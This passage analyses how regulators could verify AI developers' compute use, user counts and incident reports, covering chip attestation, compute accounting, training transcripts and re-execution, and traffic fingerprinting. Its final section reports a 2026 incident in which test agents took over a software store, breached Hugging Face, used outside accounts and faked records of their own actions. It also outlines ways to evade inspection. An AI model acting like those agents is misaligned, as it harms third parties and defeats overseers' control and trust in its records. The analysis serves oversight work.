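A developer with its own data centre can take its chips apart, while cloud customers rarely have physical access to the chips they rent. Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its enclaves are supposed to resist, and that researchers have broken the protection at low cost. Anyone who obtained a chip's key could sign false statements that appear to come from the chip, including about its location.

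*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that regulators could rely on chips that can be broken into, as long as the chips show when this has happened. Inspectors could then examine a random sample. If every altered chip reported no work, a developer would have to alter at least 5% of its chips to hide 5% of its computation. Inspectors who could recognize the tampering would need to examine 59 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. They would also need a list of the developer's chips, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions of their design would require one.

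Older chips will remain in use for years. Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from the H100's generation but offers remote attestation only for the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, even though the H100 can produce signed reports. So Kestrel's developer could not get an integrity check through the service, and a software update could not add a guarantee processor to its chips. A regulator could assume that chips without a meter ran at peak speed throughout, unless the developer had better evidence. That assumption would put Kestrel well above the American threshold, which would give its developer a strong reason to provide such evidence.

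### Privacy and remote shut-off

The basic readings reveal little about a model, but they show how busy a company's chips are, which a competitor would like to know. Outside sensors can reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite researchers who worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. The instruments that are hardest for a developer to fool may therefore also collect the most sensitive data. A regulator could reduce the risk by having the sensor analyze the signal on site and report only whether the chip was training.

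Some governments fear that American companies could also control the chips that report to them. According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, and the company denies having built any. NVIDIA says its monitoring software has no "kill switch". It has published the code for the program that runs on customers' servers, and that program can read data but not change settings.

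The fear is more reasonable for some proposed designs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installed an update every three months or so. Whoever controlled the updates could then disable the chip by withholding them. But checking a report does not require this power. They also describe a version that only verifies claims, without forced updates, which a regulator could choose if it wanted only accurate compute figures.

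### What chips can support today

The table applies these limits to claims that a developer such as Kestrel's might make.

| Reported claim | What chips can support today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "These are genuine chips with approved firmware" | Remote attestation, for each enrolled Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip | Chips the owner did not enrol, and a check on the manufacturer |
| "This cluster is in Texas" | Timed replies can show that the chips are near a landmark | Any requirement that covers chips inside the United States |
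| "The chips ran for 100 days" | Telemetry, if the owner has not altered it | Readings that the chip itself signs |
| "They were serving users, not training" | Classifiers and outside sensors, which have worked in small experiments | Tests in large data centres |
| "The model got this score on a private test" | Enclaves, in prototype | Support for the largest models |
| "Training took 9.6 × 10^25 operations" | A rough estimate from telemetry | A meter that the owner cannot alter |
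| "Those operations produced the model we released" | Nothing for a frontier training run | Receipts that link each stage of training to the next |
| "We carried out no other large run" | Nothing | Meters on every chip and a complete list of chips |

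## Accounting for all the computing in a data centre

A developer's list of jobs can be accurate but incomplete. To find a missing job, a regulator has to compare the declared jobs with everything the chips could have done in the same period. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparison compute accounting and treats it as one half of verification. The other half is confirming that each declared job happened as described. A developer that wants to cheat will target whichever half is weaker.

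The two halves also support each other. For example, Kestrel's developer could say that it used the 67 million H100-hours missing from its falsified filing to serve customers. But at 10% utilisation, a model of Kestrel's size would have processed about 30 trillion tokens with that much computing, and the developer would need records of them.

### A month's balance

The regulator multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the month, and the developer then has to account for the total:

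**capacity = declared training + declared deployment + other declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder**

Chip-hours are a better unit than operations for this accounting, because the number of chip-hours in a month is fixed, while the number of operations depends on how efficiently the chips work.

Osprey is an invented cluster of 50,000 H100s, so it has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The table shows what its developer declared and what the chips did.

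| Use | Declared (million chip-hours) | Actual (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 16.0 | 12.8 |
| Deployment | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Other declared work, such as experiments and safety tests | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Idle time and repairs | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Unexplained remainder | 1.0 | – |
| Undeclared run | – | 8.2 |
| **Total** | **36.0** | **36.0** |

The developer truthfully reported which models it trained and how many tokens it processed, and lied only about utilisation. The declared training took 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which requires 16 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation but only 12.8 million at 50%. Serving customers at 15% utilisation instead of the declared 10% freed another 4 million. At 50% utilisation, the undeclared run could perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the month, enough to exceed the EU's threshold. It would pass the American one in about seven months.

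These differences in utilisation are plausible. Baker and colleagues put the possible range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of job, the hardware and the software.

Even a small amount of unaccounted-for computing matters if it recurs. One million chip-hours a month is less than 3% of Osprey's capacity, but over a year it could provide 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold.

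### Narrowing the uncertainty about utilisation

Baker and colleagues suggest crediting a developer only with the chip-hours that an efficient operator would have needed. If the regulator assumed 50% utilisation for Osprey's training and 15% for its deployment, the unexplained remainder would rise from 1 million to 8.2 million chip-hours and expose the hidden run. However, an honest developer that had achieved only 40% and 10% would face the same gap. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest using the best utilisation that similar clusters have achieved in practice, and perhaps helping less efficient developers reach it.

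The regulator could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' electricity use. This is difficult because the energy needed for each operation depends on factors such as the number format, the movement of data in memory and the temperature. Training software also often repeats calculations to avoid storing their results, so the chips perform more operations than training strictly requires. A developer could attribute unexplained electricity use to this repetition. Baker and colleagues would limit how much repetition a developer may claim, though this would make training somewhat less efficient.

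*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines a case where the developer controls the number formats, the chips' clock speeds and the values the chips multiply, while the inspector sees only total power. The analysis assumes that the meter's readings can be trusted and that the declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran, so the regulator has to test that separately.

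A more detailed approach compares the power readings with the pattern each declared job should produce. Kimpson, whose sensor detected hidden training on a single chip, also tested whether such patterns stay the same from day to day. The pattern for generating text was stable over five days, and on the test day the software wrongly flagged 0.6% of the readings. Idle chips were less predictable. The software flagged 9% of one set of idle readings but 0.1% of a set from the day before. At the higher rate, a regulator would have to query about 360,000 of Osprey's 4 million idle chip-hours.

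### Training transcripts

To confirm that a declared training run happened, the regulator needs a record of how the model developed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that developers keep a training transcript for every run. It would contain the training data in the order it was used, the settings (including the seed for any random choices) and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals.

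Shavit's design links the transcript to particular chips. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the data that changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector who later examined the chip would ask the developer for a transcript that leads to exactly that part of the model. A developer that had left the run off its list would have to invent a transcript.

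A large run uses so many chips that inspectors would need to examine only a few. For a developer with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, Shavit calculates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run twice the limit. A limit of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP would require about 3,000 inspections a year. These figures assume that inspectors know how many chips the developer has and can recognize any it has tampered with.

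A developer might try to forge a transcript by claiming that the parameters on the chip were the random numbers from which training began, or by reporting one long run as several short ones. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed. The developer could also file a hash of its data and settings before training, when it does not yet know what the chips will record. Filing in advance does not work well for reinforcement learning, because some of the data does not exist until training has begun.

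Baker and colleagues add a test for memorisation. A model usually does especially well on text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should show traces of the latest data in the transcript. They warn that researchers have tested such defences only in limited experiments. No known method rules out every forgery. For example, a developer could submit a program that appears to train the model but actually copies in finished parameters hidden in the data.

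### Repeating a random sample of the work

Repeating all of Kestrel's training would take as much computing as the original run. The regulator can instead choose random segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. For each segment, it loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding.

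If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the regulator checks *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one false segment is:

**probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 1% of the claims are false, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the regulator has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim.

| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
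|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The required number of checks does not grow with the size of the run, but the cost of each check depends on the length of a segment. If Kestrel's declared training has 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes about 2 million H100-hours, or $4 million at $2 an hour. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments reduces that to $400,000 but requires ten times as many checkpoints. If each checkpoint takes 6 terabytes, the hard drives to store them would cost about €11 million instead of €1 million, at early-2026 prices. The developer would pay for the storage and the regulator might pay for the repeated training, so they could disagree about the best segment length.

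The formula assumes that every check of a false segment exposes it. If a check exposes a false segment only half the time, the regulator needs about 600 checks to reach the same 95%. Random checks are also poor at finding a single false segment. A developer might join the records of two different runs, leaving only one false segment out of 10,000, and 300 checks would have just a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running a test that takes little computing on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

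Repeating a calculation confirms the result, but not how long the developer's chips spent on it. A developer could falsely account for the chip time used by a hidden run by declaring the same job twice or padding its program with calculations that the chips never performed. The regulator can search for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect padding to be harder to detect.

Deployment is easier to repeat exactly than training. In the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya argues that a checker can reproduce a model's answers exactly if the developer records details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, using software that imitates the chip's rounding. A commenter on the draft accepted the argument for deployment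 but not for training, where a single unpredictable component in the data pipeline or software can change the result.

The same commenter warned that if false alarms are common, a developer can hide real violations among them until inspectors get used to dismissing mismatches. Cankaya acknowledges that a failed check could come from cheating, a hardware fault or a bug in the inspection software, and leaves the procedure for telling these causes apart to later work.

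Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually let a regulator check calculations without repeating them. A proof shows that a particular calculation produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. Cankaya's draft cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, 300 proofs would take just under three days on one chip. Frontier models are much larger, and the proofs do not yet reproduce exactly how AI chips round numbers.

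### Recording network traffic

A regulator could also look for undeclared work in the traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that would copy a random sample of it. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only a small part of the traffic. The regulator would then have to determine whether the sample matched the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call "an unsolved problem".

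*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording only what enters and leaves the data centre. A device would hash this traffic and send the hashes to the inspector, while the developer kept the data. Later, the inspector would pick some hashes at random. The developer would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the calculations behind it.

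The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that engineers have already built similar traffic filters that run at that speed, and estimate that a demonstration would take a small team a few months. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, they estimate that storing a year's outgoing data would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

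Such records would help check Osprey's deployment figure, because the regulator could see how many tokens left the building. But the device would not detect a hidden run whose results stayed inside. It could also miss a model being smuggled out in ordinary answers. Repeated calculations can differ slightly from the originals, and a developer could use these differences to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a developer could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster this way in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely close this channel.

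### What a domestic regulator can leave out

Most of these designs are for treaties between states that do not trust each other, such as the United States and China. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Both of their main approaches need a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together, so that each can test the other's secret records without seeing them. They list a roadmap for such a facility among the research still needed.

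A state in a treaty has to assume that a foreign government may help its companies cheat, and that inspectors may be spies. A domestic regulator with the power to subpoena records and witnesses can usually use simpler methods.

| Task | Between distrustful states | Within one country |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the records | Inspectors receive hashes, and machines in a secure facility open the data | Subpoena the job lists, code and logs, and keep them confidential |
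| Repeating computations | A neutral data centre | The developer's own chips under supervision, or rented ones |
| Trusting the instruments | Separate devices from each side, which check each other | Meters that the regulator buys, installs and seals |
| Questioning staff | Regular visits to a building that the other side secures, so that employees can speak privately | Interviews under oath |

A domestic regulator still needs the monthly balance, the checkpoints and the random sample. A subpoena cannot recover a checkpoint that the developer has deleted, so the law would have to specify what developers must keep and for how long. The developer should also file the hashes of all its checkpoints before the regulator chooses which segments to repeat. Otherwise the developer could fix problems in the chosen segments before the regulator repeats them. For Kestrel's 10,000 segments, the hashes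 would total about 320 kilobytes, small enough to email.

The regulator could also reduce the uncertainty about utilisation by having Osprey's developer repeat a few training segments under supervision, on the original number of chips, and timing them. If the segments took 20% less time than the developer had declared, utilisation was 50% rather than 40%, and 3.2 million of the chip-hours declared as training that month would need another explanation. The developer could supply a slower version of its program for the test, but the regulator could compare it with the version in the company's code archive and ask the engineers under oath which one they had used in the original training.

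## Checking user counts and deployment figures

The developer also supplies the deployment figure in a data centre's monthly balance, along with any count of its users. These figures matter for safety partly because a developer can make a model more capable without further training, by letting it compute for longer before it answers. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design takes perhaps only 10^24 in another that computes more during use. None of the compute thresholds Ansari reviewed includes computation during use.

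A regulator can find more outside evidence about use than about training. Customers log in, pay, download apps and buy through other companies, and most of this leaves records the developer does not control.

### From accounts to people

The hypothetical chatbot described earlier had 200 million active accounts in March. Its server logs record the account, time and model for each request, so the regulator can recount the accounts that made at least one request that month. The regulator then compares these accounts with payment and identity records. Paid accounts with heavy use but no payments need an explanation, as do payments with no matching account. Free accounts have no payments, so the regulator has to rely on phone numbers, email addresses and device identifiers. Two accounts that share a phone number probably belong to one person, but strangers in the same office may share an internet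 address.

To test for overstatement, the regulator picks accounts from the developer's count and looks for evidence that each one is real. That method can't reveal an understatement, because the missing customers are not in the count. Suppose a developer reports 9,000 business users in the EU but has 10,000, which is the EU's threshold. The regulator could randomly sample 30 European customers from the payment records and check whether each is in the developer's count. The sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one that the developer left out.

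Even an honest company can mistakenly count one person's accounts as several users. In March 2019 Twitter introduced a feature that let people link several accounts and switch between them. It then mistakenly counted every linked account as active whenever someone used the main one. Twitter (2022) corrected the error three years later, cutting its average daily users for the last quarter of 2021 from 216.6 million to 214.7 million. It explained the cause but not how its staff had noticed the error.

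The trend would not have revealed the mistake, because it affected every quarter. Growth over the year was 12.6% on the original figures and 12.5% on the corrected ones. An auditor who picked 300 of the counted accounts at random and checked each for activity would have had about a 93% chance of finding at least one false entry. Twitter could not recalculate its figures from before the last quarter of 2020 because, under its data-retention policies, it had not kept the records. User logs, like checkpoints, therefore need a legal retention period.

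Twitter also estimated, from an internal review of a sample, that false and spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its 229 million daily users in early 2022, and acknowledged that the true share could be higher. Five percent would be about 11 million accounts, six times the error Twitter had just corrected.

### Contacting a sample of users

If a regulator examines 1,000 of the chatbot's accounts and finds that 50 are automated, the true share is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%, or 7 to 13 million accounts. The regulator should pick the accounts itself and contact some of the people behind them.

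JPMorgan Chase did neither before it bought Frank, the start-up with the fake customer list. Charlie Javice had told the bank that each user had signed up for an account and supplied a name, email address and phone number, according to *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). That definition was clear enough to test, but the outside checker, the data company Acxiom, confirmed only that a file from Javice had more than 4.25 million rows, matching the claimed number of users. *JPMorgan Chose Not to Verify Javice's User Data, Witness Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports an Acxiom executive's testimony that the bank had twice turned down chances to verify the numbers. *JPMorgan set to relive 'huge mistake' at Javice fraud trial* (Van Voris and Levitt, 2025) puts the cost of the check at $1,695, which is about a hundred-thousandth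 of the purchase price.

JPMorgan discovered the fraud after the sale, when it sent marketing emails to 400,000 supposed customers and about 70% bounced (Fortune, 2025). The bank's usual delivery rate was 99%, according to FinTech Futures' *JP Morgan sues Frank founder for allegedly inflating user figures*. A test of 100 emails would have been enough to reveal a gap that wide.

Confirming that the people on a list exist doesn't show that they are users. Javice had also bought data on 4.5 million real students for $105,000, which she gave the bank for its marketing campaign. With a better list, most of the emails might have arrived. To show that someone is a user, a checker has to find that person's activity in the server logs or ask them whether they have ever used the product. Questioning the engineers can also help, since Frank's director of engineering had refused to create the fake data.

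### App rankings and bots

Research companies estimate app downloads and website visits from panels of people who agree to share what they do on their phones and computers. These estimates are better for checking trends than totals. If a developer reports that its users doubled but no panel shows growth, the regulator should ask why. The panels largely miss use by businesses that connect their own software to a model.

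A company can also pay for downloads that make its app look popular. The social app IRL told investors in 2021 that it had 12 million users and had grown because people invited their friends. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), alleged in its complaint against IRL's founder, Abraham Shafi, that the company had spent $5.7 million on advertisements that offered rewards, such as extra lives in a game, for downloading the app. Each download cost less than $1, compared with as much as $5 to $7 through ordinary online advertising. The campaign regularly put IRL among the top 20 social apps in Apple's store. Download estimates would not have exposed this, because the downloads were real. Counting how many people came back a month later would have been more useful.

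After IRL's board removed its CEO, Shafi, in April 2023, a forensic analysis for a board committee concluded that 95% of the users with detailed usage data were probably bots. SFist (2024) reported this as 95% of all users. However, *CEO who ran tech unicorn once valued at $1.2 billion charged* (Gerut, 2025) reports that another outside firm found little bot activity and that the founders deny the bot allegations. The fraud charges against Shafi, who has denied wrongdoing, mainly concern hidden advertising and personal spending, so a court may never settle how many users were real.

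Investigators can disagree widely about how many accounts are bots because they have to infer it from the accounts' behavior. A regulator should therefore choose its test for bots before it sees the results, and report how much the user count changes under a stricter or looser test.

The SEC also alleged that Shafi had a marketing agency relabel advertising costs as cloud computing and text messaging. IRL's board saw $13.5 million of infrastructure spending for 2021, when the real figure was about $3.4 million. The board's accounts would have misled anyone who used them to judge whether IRL was serving millions of people. Bills obtained directly from Amazon and Google would have shown the difference.

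### Matching figures from resellers

A developer may see all of a reseller's customers as one account, or not see them at all if the reseller runs the model on its own servers. The regulator can ask each reseller how many customers it has and how many tokens they used in the same month. It can then compare the tokens the reseller bought with those the developer recorded as sold.

The regulator could subtract people counted by both companies without either company sharing names. The chatbot's developer and the phone maker could each hash their customers' email addresses with the same secret key, and the regulator could count the matches. It would find at most 40 million, the true overlap in March, because it would miss people who gave the two companies different addresses.

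Ansari notes that verifying customers' identities is harder for this kind of traffic than for large training jobs, because the requests are small, numerous and often generated by programs. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes more on users' privacy. Totals and hashes reduce this intrusion because the regulator never reads the requests themselves.

The regulator could locate business users by the tax numbers on their invoices. Internet addresses are weaker evidence because someone may connect through a server in another country, a problem Twitter acknowledged with its own location figures. The regulator can check where the model itself runs by comparing the server logs with the cloud providers' bills for each site.

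### Whether the chips could have processed the tokens

A fake account on a social network costs almost nothing to maintain, but an AI model uses computing for every token it generates. A regulator can therefore test a token count against the number of chips. If a developer reports 10^15 tokens a month on a model with 10^11 active parameters, the work, at 2 operations per active parameter for each token, comes to:

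2 × 10^11 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^26 operations

The workload comes to about 2 × 10^26 operations a month, twice the American training threshold. An H100 running in BF16 at 20% utilisation performs about 5.1 × 10^20 operations in 30 days, so the developer would need about 390,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 390 to 550 megawatts.

| Assumptions | H100s needed |
|---|---|
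| BF16 at 20% utilisation | 390,000 |
| BF16 at 10% utilisation | 780,000 |
| FP8 at 20% utilisation | 195,000 |
| FP8 at peak speed throughout | 39,000 |
| BF16 at 20%, but half the tokens are cached and a model a tenth the size handles 80% of the rest | 55,000 |

Cached tokens come from text that the developer has already processed, such as a long document about which a user asks several questions. Reusing the stored results takes very little computing.

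If the developer had only 30,000 H100s, it could not have processed all 10^15 tokens with this model. With 500,000 it could have, but it might have used the chips for something else. A developer hiding a training run has a reason to overstate its deployment, so the regulator should also compare the token count with sales.

At $2 an hour, 390,000 chips cost about $560 million a month, or 56 cents per million tokens. A developer that earned only $100 million from the model would have to explain who paid for the rest. If the 210 million people who used the chatbot directly or through the phone maker accounted for all 10^15 tokens a month, each would average about 160,000 tokens a day, or more than 100,000 words. Few people read or write that much, so most of the tokens would have to come from agents, businesses or automatic features.

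### What developers' announcements leave undefined

AI developers usually announce their users per week or month, or their tokens per minute or month, in a sentence or two. Readers cannot tell from a headline figure of 10^15 tokens a month whether the total includes users' prompts, cached text, reasoning that users never see, or the developer's own use. The figure may also combine large and small models, which can reduce the chips needed for the same total from 390,000 to 55,000. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a developer's count can rise after it changes models even if people write the same amount.

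Announcements of user numbers often leave out whether people had to log in and how the company treated second accounts, agents and automatic summaries. Twitter, by contrast, explained in its results which accounts it counted, how it averaged the daily figures and what could make them wrong. AI developers could attach a similar note to each announcement.

### Use inside the developer

Payments, app stores and resellers provide no evidence about a model that only the developer's own staff and agents use, even though that use can be very large. Osprey's developer declared 3 million chip-hours a month for experiments, safety tests and similar work. At 10% utilisation, a model with 10^11 active parameters could generate about 5 trillion tokens a month with that compute. This is equivalent to 41,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second continuously.

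The state laws require quarterly summaries covering "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, in the words of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows one only if the state agrees. Illinois also requires its agency's agreement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

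These provisions require developers to summarize their risk assessments, but not to report how many employees or agents used a model, what they used it for or how many tokens it processed. A developer that made no assessment during a quarter could argue that it had nothing to send, although its published framework must describe how it assesses the risk from internal use. California also doesn't require a public transparency report for a model used only internally, because its law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Legislators considered requiring developers to publish risk assessments for internal models, but replaced this with confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

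To test a summary, a regulator would need the developer's internal logs. The statements below are invented examples.

| Statement in a summary | Records to request | Possible contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff began using the model in June" | Requests to internal servers, by model version | Regular use in April |
| "Only 200 researchers have access" | Account permissions and requests by account | Agents working through shared accounts |
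| "A person reviews every code change the model makes" | Code archive and approval records | Changes with no approval, or long ones approved within seconds |
| "The model cannot reach our training systems" | Network and permission logs | Successful connections |

The developer controls all these records, and they may be incomplete even if nobody has altered them. An engineer can load a copy of the model directly onto a cluster, and the internal servers' request logs will not show its work. The regulator should therefore calculate how much chip time the logged requests needed and compare that figure with the data centre's balance. If the requests account for 1 million of Osprey's 3 million chip-hours and the records of experiments and tests account for another million, the developer still has to explain the remaining million.

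From 2028, developers covered by the Illinois law must give an independent auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for its work, according to Wilson Sonsini. An auditor could argue that these materials include the internal logs.

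## Checking incident reports and finding incidents never reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model the system used. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were two of its own models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model.

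In August OpenAI published a technical report with a longer chronology, which shows that some of its staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages in a shared software store. An internal team notices this, along with some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
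| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage. Staff find that agents have taken control of the software store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
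| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, so the public would have heard about it even if OpenAI had not disclosed it. The June takeover of OpenAI's software store had no outside victim, and outsiders know about it only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

### What the state laws count as an incident

The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of four things:

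1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws reserve this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
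4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

Nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why it might not. The agents may not have deceived OpenAI if they were just using every available means to solve their task. The damage was also limited, so the breach may not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company. But a developer has to report only if every condition is met. In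 September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the hack did not meet the threshold.

A developer may not have the facts it needs to apply this definition until weeks after a report is due. California's 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have passed on 4 August. On 26 August, outside investigators published their finding that some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions. This supports the case for deception, although the agents seemed to be trying to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff.

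Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, demonstrate advanced dangerous capabilities or reveal a failure of safety or security, even if nobody has been harmed. OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to define serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not the takeover of OpenAI's own software store two weeks earlier.

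### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited the evaluator METR to study the agents' behavior. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the only external investigation of the breach. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

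They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to the agents' behavior.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR states that the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

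OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR used these to establish that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved. The agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined in partly to help the others.

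At first, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a set of 1,196, which it had selected by searching for agents that had interacted with the main message board. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A regulator could use the same test on any collection of records from a developer.

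The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had shut it down, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their agreement also excluded the earlier incidents in training, anything after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. METR could therefore describe how the attack unfolded but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests after the alert on 27 June.

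Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR relied on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and made a number of mistakes. METR noticed no case of the model misleading it, but could not rule this out. Using another company's model would have avoided the conflict of interest, but that model's safety filters might have blocked the work. This happened when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, and it had to run an open-weight model on its own computers instead. A regulator would need to have a suitable model ready before an incident.

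Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. Another developer could refuse to give investigators access, or offer them two days and 285 transcripts.

### Checking a report against other records

California's SB 53 requires only that an incident report include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. To check such a report, a regulator has to obtain the underlying records.

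The first task is to preserve the logs. The regulator has to consider tampering by AI agents as well as by the company. METR found faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples it found were small tests, but larger, successful tampering might have left no trace. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control over the system to edit or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially changed the record, but could not rule it out. Developers could reduce this risk by continuously copying their logs to storage that neither the models nor the staff running the tests can alter.

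The regulator can then compare the developer's timeline with the victim's. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this themselves on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The dates also fit, since OpenAI places the compromise between 11 and 13 July, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis found roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

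Matching timelines requires precise times. The transcripts METR received gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct the action times, and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Record-keeping rules should therefore require a timestamp for every action.

A victim's records cover only what reached the victim, so the regulator has to ask the developer about the rest. Most of the questions in the table below come from Arnold and Llerena, and the last column shows why the answers matter.

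| Question | Records to request | What OpenAI later disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| How and when did staff find out? | Alerts and staff messages | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Earlier incident files | Agents had been exchanging messages since May |
| When did the company warn those affected? | Emails and call records | It told Hugging Face on 20 July |
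| When did testing resume, and who approved it? | Approvals and test schedules | Hacking tests resumed two days after the 5 July alert |
| Who else was affected? | Lists of accounts and credentials the agents used | Agents had accessed four accounts on other services |

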